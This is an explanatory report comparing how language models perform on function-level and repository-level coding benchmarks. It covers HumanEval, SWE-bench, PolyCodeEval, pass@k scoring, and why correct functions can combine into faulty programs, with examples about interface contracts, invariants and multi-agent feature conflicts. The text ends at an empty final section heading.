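# Language model code evaluation at function level versus repository level

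## What is being compared when code is tested by function or by repository?

Function-level and repository-level evaluation both measure how well a language model handles code. In function-level evaluation, the model writes or judges one function, a short named piece of a program, with or without the surrounding code. In repository-level evaluation, the model's work must fit into a project of many files, several of which it may change or create. The best-known tests are HumanEval (2021) for functions and SWE-bench (2023) for repositories. Models have generally scored much higher on function-level tests. This could be because it is harder to make many pieces of code work together, or because researchers build and score the two kinds of test differently.

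### The parts of a program

A function takes inputs, follows a set of instructions and returns an output. For example, an online shop might have a function called `price_with_tax`, which takes the name of a product and returns its price in pounds, so "mug" gives 12. Functions are written in text files, and a repository (or codebase) is the complete set of files in a software project, along with the project's history.

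If the shop's checkout file calls `price_with_tax`, and that function is in a separate pricing file, the checkout has a cross-file dependency, meaning its code works only if the code in the other file behaves as expected. The checkout relies on the function's interface, which is its name, inputs, outputs and behaviour. If a programmer rewrites `price_with_tax` to return pence instead of pounds, the checkout charges £1,200 for a £12 mug, although nobody has changed the checkout file. Every part of the program that handles money must use the same unit. Programmers call this a global invariant, a condition that must hold across the whole program. Every part that can affect it must preserve it. Integration is the work of making separately written parts build and run correctly together.

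Tests are small programs that run other code and compare the result with the right answer. A unit test checks one piece of code alone, such as the price that `price_with_tax` returns for a mug. An integration test checks several pieces together, for example by putting a mug in a basket and checking the amount charged. If a programmer changes `price_with_tax` to return pence and updates its unit test to expect 1,200, but leaves the basket code expecting pounds, the unit test will pass and the integration test will fail.

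Programmers usually describe a change as a diff, the list of lines that it adds and removes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a short diff that fixes Django, a Python framework for building websites. It adds two lines to one file, which end a function early if the username or password is missing and so avoid an unnecessary database query. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for review before it becomes part of the repository. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps, so it can look up how other code uses a function, or run the tests and try again.

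### A HumanEval task

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They wrote HumanEval's 164 Python problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to many existing exercises.

One of the easier problems asks for a function called `incr_list`, which adds one to each element of a list. The model is given the function's opening line (which contains its name and input), a one-sentence description in English, and two examples, one of which turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4. The model writes the rest, which can be a single line. There are no other files to consult or existing code to break. A script then runs the finished function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no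 harm, and compares its outputs with the right answers. Problems have an average of 7.7 tests each, and an attempt counts as correct only if it passes them all.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Its chance of success was about 0.9 on `incr_list` and 0.005 on a function that undoes a simple letter-shuffling cipher.

Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval's problems, even under stricter testing. HumanEval+ keeps the 164 problems and adds about 764 tests to each, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on HumanEval+. With a single attempt per problem, Claude Opus 5 solved 95.24%, GPT-6 Astra 94.76%, and o3-pro, the weakest of the eight, 90.73%. The differences at the top are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so HumanEval+ can no longer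 rank the best models. The problems have also been public for years, and Li and colleagues cannot rule out that they were in the models' training data.

### A SWE-bench task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an "issue" (a user's bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

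In one of them, a user of the charting library matplotlib complains that the function `subplots` raises an error when an option is given 1 or 0 instead of True or False. The model gets the text of the complaint and the repository as it stood before the human fix, and it must produce a diff. The grading script restores the old repository, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the model's diff and runs the tests, which the model never sees. One test failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the bug is gone. The other 39 passed both before and after, so they check whether the change has broken something that used to work. The model's diff must pass all 40. Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, succeeded by loosening two conditions in a single file that the researchers had selected for it.

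In a second case, from the documentation tool Sphinx, the model found the right function and fixed the reported behaviour, but its code acted as if a configuration setting were always on. The attempt therefore failed a test that runs with the setting off.

The average SWE-bench repository has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests, far more than the models of 2023 could take in at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used retrieval, selecting parts of a repository to place in the model's input. When a keyword search selected those parts, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues. The original benchmark is now outdated, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores even on its hand-checked subset after finding faulty tests and signs that models had trained on the answers.

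### How much code to write, and how much to read

The word "level" conflates the amount of code the model must write with the amount of surrounding code available to it. HumanEval problems involve little of either, while SWE-bench problems mainly add surrounding code. The human-written fixes in SWE-bench edit an average of 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, but the median fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, so much of the benchmark requires no more writing than a function-level test.

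*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more deliberately. Its 2,590 tasks are of four types, labelled L0 to L3, all drawn from the same 58 open-source repositories in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++.

| Task type | What the model must write | What it has to work from | Tasks | Average size of the code to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: repository from a specification | Every file, including build and configuration files | A description of the software and an empty workspace | 58 | 2,464 lines |
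| L1: repository from a skeleton | All the working code of the repository | A description, plus the folders, files and interfaces with their contents removed | 58 | 2,464 lines |
| L2: one file | One complete file | A description and an outline of the file, with the rest of the repository in place | 150 | 898 lines |
| L3: one function | The body of one function | A description and the function's opening line, with the rest of the repository in place | 2,324 | 29 lines |

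L0 and SWE-bench both count as repository-level evaluation, but their tasks are nearly opposite. An L0 task requires writing thousands of lines with no existing code to read, while a SWE-bench task requires a short edit somewhere in hundreds of thousands of lines. L3 is function-level evaluation, like HumanEval, but its functions belong to real projects and may depend on code in other files.

Only the step from L0 to L1 changes what the model is given while keeping the required output the same. From L1 to L3, both change, since the model writes less code and has more finished code around it. The grading also changes. For L2 and L3, a script puts the model's code back into the original repository, where everything else already works, and runs the tests that involve that file or function. For L0 and L1, the model's own repository has to run, and it is tested with the full test suite, which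 uses public entry points such as commands.

Size alone can therefore cause a large difference in scores. An average PolyCodeEval repository is about as long as 85 of its average functions. If a model got each function right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 85 right in only 43% of repositories (0.99 to the power of 85), even if combining them posed no difficulty. A lower score on L0 than on L3 does not by itself show that cross-file dependencies cause the difference.

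Scores also depend on how the model accesses the code that a task makes available, so a result applies to a model together with its set-up. On L3, Yang and colleagues tested the same three models with only the description and the function's opening line, and again with several methods of retrieving code from the rest of the repository. On L2, they compared models working from a prompt alone with agents that could open the other files.

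Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote PolyCodeEval's task descriptions from the original code. Three models, including Sonnet, rated the descriptions, and people revised those that scored poorly. Sonnet also wrote extra tests, which raised the average share of lines that the tests run from 79.7% to 93.9%. The original code passes all 2,590 tasks, so each is at least solvable, though a description could still leave out something that a test checks.

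### Counting successes

Models produce different answers on different attempts, so a score has to state how many attempts it allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n attempts at a problem, counting the number c that pass all the tests, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts of which three are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven wrong ones, which gives 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.832, and Chen and colleagues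 show that this kind of estimate is biased.

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per task, can change a result greatly. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that one model scored 45.2% at pass@1 and 92.0% at pass@8 on HumanEval. But a high pass@8 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight answers is right. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred, when the tests were used to select a correct answer. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. Consistency can also be measured. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got at least one of five attempts right on 96.95% of HumanEval+ problems and all five right on 88.41%.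 For most purposes, the relevant figure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by a single attempt.

Larger pieces of code can fail before any test runs, so Yang and colleagues report three rates. The build rate is the share of tasks whose generated code compiles, meaning it can be turned into a runnable program without error. The test-pass rate is the average fraction of tests passed among the tasks that compiled. The full-pass rate is the share of all tasks whose code compiles and passes every test. Suppose that six programs out of ten compile, and that two of those pass all their tests while the other four pass 90%. The build rate is then 60%, the test-pass rate 93% and the full-pass rate 20%. PolyCodeEval found a similar pattern for whole repositories. The test-pass rate is the highest of the three because it leaves out the programs that didn't compile and gives partial credit to the rest.

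A model that reviews code needs different measures. Recall is the share of the real defects that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. If a program has 30 defects and the model reports 20, of which 15 are real, its recall is 50% (15 of 30) and its precision is 75% (15 of 20).

All the measures above for written code require running it, which is slow and needs a working installation of each project. Comparing the text of the model's answer with a reference solution takes much less time and setup, but it doesn't reliably show whether the code works. Two programmers can write the same function in ways that share few words, while changing a plus to a minus can break a function and leave the text almost identical. Chen and colleagues tested BLEU, a score that counts overlapping word sequences, and found that the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped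 heavily, with wrong programs often scoring higher than right ones. For larger pieces of code, text similarity also gives little information about whether the program compiles or whether its files work together.

Asking another language model to judge the code without running it can also go wrong. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 problems. This time, two specially trained versions of a small model produced invalid Python on 63% to 67% of attempts, yet the judge's scores hardly changed. For one version, the share of problems on which the judge accepted at least one of 32 answers fell from 96.67% to 93.95%. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge accepted at least one answer on 96.44% of problems, but when Fetanat ran the code, at least one answer passed the tests on 28.27%.

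## How far does accuracy fall from functions to whole repositories?

The most direct comparison so far is PolyCodeEval (Yang et al., October 2026), whose tasks all come from the same 58 repositories. The best full-pass rates were 71.7% for functions, 76.7% for files and 22.4% for whole repositories, or 31.0% when the system started from a skeleton (the repository's structure without its working code). Accuracy stays roughly level from functions to files, then drops by more than half for whole repositories.

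Many earlier comparisons took functions from one benchmark and repositories from another, so differences in subject, language or test quality could have produced the gap in accuracy. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues reviewed more than 120 repositories and kept the 58 that they could build and test without private services or passwords. Eighteen came from earlier benchmarks and 40 from GitHub. Thirteen are in Python, 12 in Go, and 11 each in JavaScript, Java and C++. The function tasks exclude functions with bodies shorter than three lines and those that only read or set a value. Each of the 150 file tasks contains at least three functions that meet these criteria.

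This selection favours well-maintained open-source projects with good tests, so private or ageing codebases could give different results. Models may also have seen some of the original code in training, because the projects are public.

### Building, then passing every test

At function level, 84% of successful builds pass everything (the 71.7% full-pass rate divided by the 85.4% build rate).

| What the system wrote | Best system | Build rate | Full-pass rate | Share of builds that pass every test |
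|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | RepoCoder with GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 71.7% | 84% |
| One file | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 76.7% | 87% |
| Repository from a skeleton | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 31.0% | 50% |
| Repository from a specification | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 22.4% | 30% |

RepoCoder is a 2023 research method that searches the repository for relevant code, drafts the function, and searches again using the draft. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Codex here means OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name.

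Of the 58 repositories that Claude Code wrote from a specification, 43 built and 13 passed every test. If those 43 had passed at the same rate as files (87%), the full-pass rate would have been about 65%. Build failures therefore explain about 12 points of the drop from 76.7%, and failed tests explain the other 42. With a skeleton, the two causes contribute about equally. Fewer repositories built, probably because the new code had to fit a fixed structure, but half of those that built passed every test.

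The repositories that Claude Code wrote from a specification and that built passed an average of 91.0% of their tests, almost the same as the 92.5% for functions. The low full-pass rate mostly reflects programs that do much of what they should but get something wrong. Such a program may be useful to a programmer who plans to repair it, but the 22.4% full-pass rate is the relevant figure for someone who plans to run it without reading the code.

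### Does size explain the drop?

Codex completed 76.7% of files, far more than it would if mistakes in different functions were independent. In that case, a system that got each function right 71.7% of the time would complete a file with three functions only 37% of the time (0.717³), and larger files even less often.

Mistakes must therefore cluster, or functions must be easier to write as part of a whole file. Both are plausible. A model that has understood a file's conventions will probably get most of its functions right, while one that has misread a shared data type may get most of them wrong. The systems also differed, since Codex could open any file in the repository and RepoCoder worked from selected excerpts. But even with only a prompt, the models completed a larger share of files than of functions: 55.3% against 48.8% for GPT-5.4, and 57.3% against 40.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The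 prompt for a file outlines the whole file and describes each missing function, so it gives the model more information.

We can be more confident that accuracy doesn't drop from functions to files than that it rises. With only 150 files, sampling error alone gives Codex's score on files a 95% range of about 69% to 83%, which includes the score for functions.

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) identified a problem with interpreting failures on repository-level tasks. These tasks usually require writing or changing classes, which are groups of related functions and data, so a model could fail because it writes classes poorly or because it has trouble with the surrounding repository. The file results help separate these causes. Files are often about the size of a class or larger, and the best agent completes about three-quarters of them when the surrounding code already works, so difficulty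 writing code of this size is unlikely to be the main reason that whole repositories fail.

Length explains some of the drop from files to repositories. The average PolyCodeEval repository is about 2.7 times as long as the average file. If each file-sized portion of a repository had an independent 76.7% chance of being right, 48% of repositories would pass. Length would then account for a little over half of the drop to 31.0% or 22.4%, and for less if mistakes cluster. The estimate is rough because sizes vary widely. More than two-thirds of the files have under 500 lines, while six of the repositories have over 6,000.

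A system that writes a whole repository must also make its own files work together, with no existing working code to check them against.

### Is the comparison fair?

Yang and colleagues used the same two models throughout but ran no system at all four levels, so the best scores come from different systems. The best results for GPT-5.4 were 71.7% for functions, 76.7% for files, 29.3% for repositories generated from a skeleton and 20.7% for repositories generated from a specification. For Sonnet 4.6, they were 59.4%, 57.3%, 31.0% and 22.4%. Accuracy fell sharply from files to repositories for both models, with no clear drop from functions to files.

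Both agents scored much lower on repositories written from a specification than on files. Codex fell from 76.7% to 20.7%, and Claude Code fell from 56.7% to 22.4%. Claude Code's drop is smaller partly because 20 of its 150 file attempts produced nothing to grade, some because they ran past a ten-minute limit. Without those attempts, its file score would be about 65%.

The difference in tests is harder to dismiss, because only whole repositories are run against the complete suite, and passing every test is harder when there are more of them. Suppose that code passes any one test with a probability of 91%, independently of the others. The same code would then pass two out of two tests 83% of the time and thirteen out of thirteen 29% of the time, close to the 84% for functions and the 30% for repositories generated from a specification.

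Real tests aren't independent, because one bug often makes several fail. This calculation therefore shows only that the number of tests could have a very large effect. That effect is partly reasonable, since a longer program does more things and its users need all of them to work. But the drop from 84% to 30% does not mean that each part of a generated repository is nearly three times less likely to be right. Grading generated repositories one feature at a time, with only the tests for that feature, would give a closer comparison.

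The sample of repositories is also small. The 95% range is about 14% to 35% for the score from a specification (13 successes out of 58) and 21% to 44% for the score from a skeleton (18 out of 58). These ranges overlap, so the benefit of a skeleton is uncertain, although each agent gained 8.6 points from it. Neither range is close to the score for files.

The three models tested in PolyCodeEval, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, are no longer the strongest. Some newer models have been tested on *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents also build repositories from written descriptions, and they still fail most of its tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 fully solved 22.1% of NL2Repo-Bench's 104 tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 19.2%, compared with 8.7% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

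That low score may reflect the design of NL2Repo-Bench as much as the ability of the models. All 13 models did better on E2E-SWE's tasks, even though the original programs there are longer, with a median of 7,360 lines compared with 1,500 to 4,000 in NL2Repo-Bench. *E2E-SWE* concludes that something other than task complexity lowers the NL2Repo-Bench scores. Within NL2Repo-Bench, scores do fall as tasks get harder, and possibly as they get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, averaged 51.8% on the easiest group of tasks and 25.1% on the hardest, with partial credit for tests passed. Between benchmarks, however, differences in how the tasks are built can outweigh differences in length or difficulty.

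### Results by language

GPT-5.4's full-pass rates vary widely between languages. The scores for functions come from RepoCoder and the others from Codex.

| Language | Functions | Files | Repositories from a skeleton | Repositories from a specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 78.5% | 66.0% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| Go | 72.2% | 82.9% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Java | 65.4% | 82.8% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| JavaScript | 77.3% | 88.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
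| Python | 42.1% | 61.5% | 23.1% | 7.7% |

Scores drop from files to repositories in all five languages. The change from functions to files is less uniform. C++, for example, has the highest score for functions but a clearly lower one for files. With only 11 to 13 repositories per language, one success changes a repository score by eight or nine points, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

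Some of the differences are too large to dismiss in this way. With a skeleton, the share of Codex's repositories that built fell from 72.7% to 27.3% in Java but rose from 50.0% to 75.0% in Go, opposite effects that an overall average doesn't show.

Some mistakes that count as build failures in other languages count as test failures in Python. When Codex worked from a specification, 12 of its 13 Python repositories built, but only one passed every test. Python has no separate compilation step, so a call to a nonexistent function may cause no error until the program reaches that line. A Java or C++ compiler would normally reject the same call before any test ran.

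Python also has the lowest scores for both functions and files. This matters for older results, because many of the best-known benchmarks test only Python.

### Earlier tests with functions from real projects

Accuracy also drops when the task is still a single function but comes from a real project. According to the results of Li, Ko and colleagues in the first section, GPT-5.4 solves at least 88% of the short, self-contained problems in HumanEval+ with one attempt. It solved 48.8% of PolyCodeEval's functions, which come from real projects, when given a description and an opening line, and 71.7% with RepoCoder.

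Between 2023 and 2025, several groups built benchmarks to study this first drop. The groups often called their tasks "repository-level code generation", but the model writes only one function, so this report counts them as function-level evaluations. The benchmarks measure how well models write a function that depends on other code, but not how well they write all of the code themselves.

*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 230 Python and 230 Java functions from open-source projects and separated standalone functions, which use only the language and its standard library, from functions that need other code. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 35.9% of the standalone Python functions and 15.5% of the others. In Java, the figures were 64.9% and 19.7%. The prompts included no surrounding code, so the model often had to guess the names of functions defined there.

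Dependencies look less important in the more detailed results. In Python, ChatGPT solved 52.3% of functions that needed no imports but only 15.4% of those that used the standard library, which is no better than its score on functions that needed project code. The standard library is public and the model had certainly seen it in training, so some of the lower accuracy on functions with dependencies must come from those functions being harder in other ways.

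The drop in accuracy from HumanEval to CoderEval also varies by model. With ten attempts per problem, ChatGPT solved 73.0% of HumanEval and 30.0% of CoderEval's Python functions. CodeGen, a much smaller model, showed no drop, solving 22.8% and 23.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's problems involve harder algorithms, which ChatGPT handled well and the small models did not. A gap between two benchmarks can widen because models improve faster on one of them.

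Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed the *DevEval* benchmark to match ordinary software more closely. They examined over a million functions from 500 Python projects, found that 73% depended on other code in the project, and kept the same proportion in the benchmark. Thirteen developers wrote the function descriptions. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored at least 80% on HumanEval, solved 53.0% of the DevEval functions when given the rest of the file and 17.4% without it.

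RepoExec went further and put the code that each function depends on directly into the prompt. It has 355 Python functions, of which 22.8% have cross-file dependencies. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) reports that the best model, DeepSeek-R1, still solved only 42.6%. GPT-4o used 81.4% of the supplied code, more than DeepSeek-R1 did, but solved only 37.1% of the functions, so calling the right code is evidently not enough. Letting GPT-3.5 see the error messages and try again raised its score from 27.0% to 42.0% in three rounds, which suggests that many of its mistakes were easy to fix once a test had exposed them.

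The lowest headline result came from REPOCOD, which Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* The benchmark contains 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, and 50.8% of them need code from elsewhere in the repository. None of the ten models tested solved more than 30% of the functions with one attempt. REPOCOD uses an average of 314 tests per function, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval, so scores may be lower both because the functions are harder and because the tests catch more mistakes.

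Unclear descriptions are another possible cause. *MRG-Bench* (Li, Gao and Zhang, 2025) tested models on writing 383 functions in Python, Java and Go that call other code from their repositories, with the original programmers' comments as instructions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 32.5% on average. When the researchers had a model classify the failures, it attributed most to misunderstanding what the function should do and fewer to not knowing how to do it. The comments for the Go functions average only 38 tokens (word fragments), so they leave out much that a programmer on the project would know.

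These scores are old, but performance still depends on surrounding code. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) retested two of the benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3.2. Given only a function's opening line, the model solved 24.0% of CoderEval's Python functions and 13.9% of DevEval's. With context from the best retrieval method, it solved 51.0% and 47.3%. In the retest, 209 of DevEval's 1,825 tasks failed even with the original human-written code. These tasks counted as failures for every method, so the highest possible score was 88.5%.

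## Why can correct functions add up to a faulty program?

A function is correct if it does what its own description specifies. Correct functions can still add up to a faulty program if one returns a value that isn't what the next one needs, or if one breaks a rule that the rest of the program depends on. Testing each function alone misses both faults. In some experiments, language models have to state and prove how functions fit together. They did very badly at this in 2025, but newer results make it unlikely that they are incapable of it.

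### A refund in cents and a credit in dollars

An online shop's payments file contains a function called `refund_amount`, which takes an order and returns the refund in cents. Its unit test checks that the function returns 500 for a $5 mug, and the test passes. In the accounts file, `add_credit` adds an amount in dollars to a customer's account balance. Its unit test adds 5 to a balance of $20, checks for $25 and passes.

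A programmer or coding agent then adds one line, `add_credit(account, refund_amount(order))`, to let customers take refunds as store credit. A customer who returns the $5 mug now receives $500 in credit. Both unit tests still pass, and both functions still match their descriptions. The mistake is in the new line, which should have divided the refund amount by 100, but a reader can find it only by knowing which units the functions in two other files use.

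A mismatch of this kind cost the lending platform Moonwell about $1.8 million in February 2026. The platform needed the dollar price of cbETH, a token worth slightly more than one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. Its code used the token's price in ether, about 1.12, so it valued the token at $1.12 when the market price was around $2,200. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote the pull request, but AI alone was not to blame. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to another mispriced asset in November 2025. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later accepted that senior developers could have made the same error.

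Errors in how functions work together were common long before AI wrote code. In a 1984 study by Victor Basili and B. T. Perricone, summarised in IfSQ's *39% of errors caused by interfacing*, 39% of errors came from communication between routines (an older word for functions). A 1991 study of only four products, summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), traced two major patterns of error to misunderstood interfaces. These studies counted errors in programs that people wrote, so they don't show what share of a language model's failures have the same cause.

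### When is it safe to join two functions?

Programmers use contracts to describe how functions fit together. A function's precondition is what must be true of its inputs, and its postcondition is what it guarantees about its output. If function f guarantees Q and function g requires P, passing f's output to g is safe only if every value that satisfies Q also satisfies P.

For a refund worth d dollars, `refund_amount` returns 100 × d, while `add_credit` requires d. These are equal only when d is zero, so a test of the two functions together would expose the fault unless it used a free item. A compiler would usually accept the code, because both values are plain numbers.

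A guarantee can also be true but too weak. Suppose a function searches a list and returns an item's position, or −1 if the item is missing. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, discuss a contract for such a function. It guarantees only that if the output is a valid position, the item is there. Even if the code is correct, this contract would also allow an output of −7 for a missing item. A caller that checks for −1 works now but could break when someone rewrites the search function, even if the new version meets the contract.

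"Safe" here means that the contracts alone are enough to show that the functions fit. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, applies this standard. When one function calls another, the checker uses only the called function's contract and ignores its code. This approach, called modular reasoning, lets a programmer rewrite a function without rechecking every caller, as long as the new code meets the old contract. But the contract has to include everything that any caller needs.

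### A rule that covers the whole program

The shop also keeps a ledger, a list of every amount added to or taken from each account. Each account's balance must equal the sum of its ledger entries, which is a global invariant. For example, an account with entries of +$30 and −$10 has a balance of $20. When `add_credit` adds $5, it raises the balance to $25 and writes an entry of +$5, so the invariant still holds.

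The shop then buys a competitor, and someone writes `import_balances` to copy in the competitor's customers from a file. For a customer with $40 of credit, the function sets the balance to $40 and writes no ledger entries. Its unit test checks that the balance is $40 and passes. But the customer's ledger entries sum to zero, so the import has broken the invariant. The program may run normally for weeks, until another function recalculates balances from the ledger and resets the customer's balance to zero.

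`import_balances` calls none of the other functions, so a reviewer who followed every call from it would never reach the ledger code. The two are connected through the stored balances. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to know that the invariant exists and look for all the code that can change a balance.

An invariant I survives only if every operation that can affect it preserves it, meaning that if I is true before the operation, it is also true afterwards. If I is true at the start and every operation preserves it, then by induction it is true after any number of operations. A function that updates a customer's email address preserves the shop's invariant because it changes neither balances nor entries.

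This argument fails if even one operation breaks the invariant, and the correct functions won't restore it. If `add_credit` later gives the imported customer $5, the balance becomes $45 and the entries sum to $5, so the $40 difference remains.

The argument also assumes that each operation finishes before the next one starts. Suppose two copies of `add_credit` run at the same time on a $20 balance, one adding $5 and the other $10. Both read $20. The first writes $25, and the second overwrites it with $30. Both also write their ledger entries, so the entries sum to $35 while the balance is $30. This breaks the invariant, even though `add_credit` preserves it whenever it runs alone.

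Invariants are therefore harder to review than calls. A reviewer can check a call against the two contracts involved, but has to check an invariant against all the code that can affect it, including code added a year later.

### Features that work until someone combines them

Two changes that are correct separately can also be wrong when combined. Telephone engineers called this feature interaction. Call waiting and call forwarding each specify what happens when someone calls a busy line, so a phone with both features needs a rule for which comes first.

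*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can avoid such conflicts. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents start from the same version of an open-source project, and each adds a different feature in its own copy. The agents can message each other but can't see each other's code. A script then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a combined solution for every group of features, so compatible versions always exist.

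Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. The features were the same in both conditions, so the drop comes from dividing the work. Some of it comes from conflicting edits to the same lines, which the script couldn't merge, and some from code that merged cleanly but relied on incompatible assumptions.

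Sending messages reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to the success rate. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values that their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its plans, but the other worked as if the planned code would not exist.

These agents are about a year old, and the researchers chose features that overlap. The results show that separate work can cause failures, but not how often two ordinary changes to a project would conflict.

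Sometimes no compatible version exists because the requirements conflict. Suppose the shop's managers require imports to change only balances, and also require balances to match the ledger. A program could satisfy either requirement alone, but if the file contains a new customer with $40, no program could satisfy both. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark where agents write software and prove that it meets a list of formal requirements. An agent can also prove that a requirement is impossible, that some requirements contradict each other even though a program could meet each one alone, or that the reference code is wrong. These checks exposed several errors that the researchers had missed in a manual review of the benchmark.

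### How quickly does the risk grow?

If a program has 50 functions and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is only 60.5%. Correct functions may also fail to work together, and even 20 functions form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). If every pair had to work together and each independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all 190 would work is only 15%.

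Both figures rely on assumptions that real programs don't meet. Errors tend to cluster, as the PolyCodeEval results for files suggested. If errors aren't independent, the chance that 50 parts, each 99% reliable, are all correct could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if no program has more than one faulty part, and 99% if all the faulty parts occur in the same programs. The 60.5% calculated for independent errors is therefore fairly close to the worst case.

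Two functions can also hide a mistake if they both make it. If the descriptions of `refund_amount` and `add_credit` both ask for cents but a model writes both functions to use dollars, they work together even though each one is wrong.

*Vero* shows how errors can cluster. In the strongest set-up, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the formal requirements. If failures were independent, it would complete a repository with the average 63 requirements about once in 5,000 tries, but it completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Nine of the other 16 still had more than ten requirements unproved, and Ye and colleagues found that these typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not discovered.

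Most pairs of functions also never interact. If only 30 of the 190 pairs exchange data, and each of those fits 99% of the time, all 30 fit 74% of the time. Counting calls would undercount the interacting pairs, however, because `import_balances` and the ledger code interact without either calling the other.

A small trial in *CooperBench* suggests that the number of pairs of agents has some effect. On 46 easier-than-average tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These results fall between two predictions based on the two-agent rate. If each agent succeeded or failed independently, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. If each pair did, it would be 32% and 10%, since three agents form three pairs and four form six.

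Good contracts and explicit invariants reduce the number of checks a reviewer has to make. If 20 functions can change a balance, a reviewer can check each one against the ledger rule, which takes 20 checks, instead of checking all 190 pairs of functions. The reviewer can only do this if someone has written the rule down.

### Can models write contracts that fit together?

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DafnyCOMP to test whether models can write the contracts that connect several functions. Each of its 300 programs chains two to five functions, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

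Xu and colleagues took functions with fairly complicated logic from solutions to programming puzzles, joined them in Python, and discarded combinations that failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4 then translated 1,200 of the programs into Dafny, revising each up to ten times in response to errors from the proof checker. The checker accepted 564, and the benchmark uses 300 of these. Finally, the researchers removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write them back.

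The common function `digitSum` adds up the digits of a number, so 27 gives 9. Its output is never negative. If the next function requires an input of zero or more, the contract for `digitSum` has to state that its output is at least zero. If a model leaves this out, its contract is still true, but the checker will reject the call to the next function because the contract doesn't guarantee that the input is at least zero.

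The program itself would still run correctly on every input. DafnyCOMP therefore measures whether models can write down everything that functions need from each other, not how often their programs fail.

With eight attempts at each program, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, satisfied the checker on 7.0% of programs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.0%, and the other ten models 1% or less. Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.69%, but the 13 scores in their results average about 1.3%. A revised version by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) adds 100 programs with branching patterns of calls and reports a best score of 2% on the chains.

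The 2025 version compares these results with scores of 58% and 68% on two older benchmarks that mainly test single functions. It also describes a "92% gap", which is the difference between the share of answers with valid syntax and the share that passed the checker, not a comparison of single functions with several functions.

### How much of the drop comes from combining functions?

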